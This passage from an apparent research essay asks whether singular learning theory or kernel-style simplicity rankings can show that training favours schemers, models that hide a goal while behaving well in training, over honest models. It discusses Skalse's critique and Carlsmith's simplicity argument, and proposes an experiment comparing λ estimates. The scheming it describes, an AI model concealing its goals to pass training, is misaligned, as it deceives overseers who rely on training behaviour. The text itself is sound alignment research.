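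Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize at all. His example is a learner with 15 parameters that can represent only polynomials up to the fourth degree. The theory applies to this learner because it has more parameters than it needs, but it is not a neural network and has no special ability to generalize. A preference for functions with low λ helps only if those are the functions people want, which depends on how the parameters map to functions.

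Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory answers a somewhat different question from the one many people care about, and that Skalse's preferred alternative could count as part of the theory. A commenter on Skalse's post couldn't tell, without more thought, which of two polynomials the theory would treat as simpler. Nobody should expect to judge by intuition whether honesty is simpler than scheming in a network with billions of parameters when the simpler option isn't obvious in a case with 15.

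The theory's predictions are also exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with limited data the errors may be very large, possibly exponential in the number of parameters, which could outweigh even a factor of 10^60.

### Ranking an honest goal against a hidden one

Showing that training favors schemers would require showing that a hidden goal, together with the reasoning that leads from it to good behavior in training, is simpler than an honest goal in whatever sense matters for gradient descent, and showing that training avoids schemers would require the reverse. No solvable model provides this ranking. A kernel ranks features by strength, and singular learning theory ranks solutions by λ, but neither defines the simplicity of a goal in a language model.

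The rankings can also disagree. In the earlier example with five weak signs of a mistake and one strong sign of the user's doubt, the fixed kernel favored the mistake rule, while the network of products favored the doubt rule. So a theorem that training favors simple solutions doesn't by itself support either side.

For now, the theoretical arguments about scheming are analogies. The addition example is somewhat stronger, because it refutes the claim that training must produce the more numerous kind of solution. The theorems of singular learning theory are sound for Bayesian learning, but their application to hidden goals remains an analogy until someone can compare λ for the two kinds of solution.

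Estimating λ for trained networks is an active research topic, discussed in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with one of the theory's main proponents. Researchers could train one model to be honest and another to hide a goal, check that they behave alike in training, and compare their estimated λ. But they would have chosen the hidden goal themselves, whereas Carlsmith's simplicity argument is that training can find whichever hidden goal is simplest. Even if the chosen goal turned out to be more complex than honesty, a simpler hidden goal might still exist.
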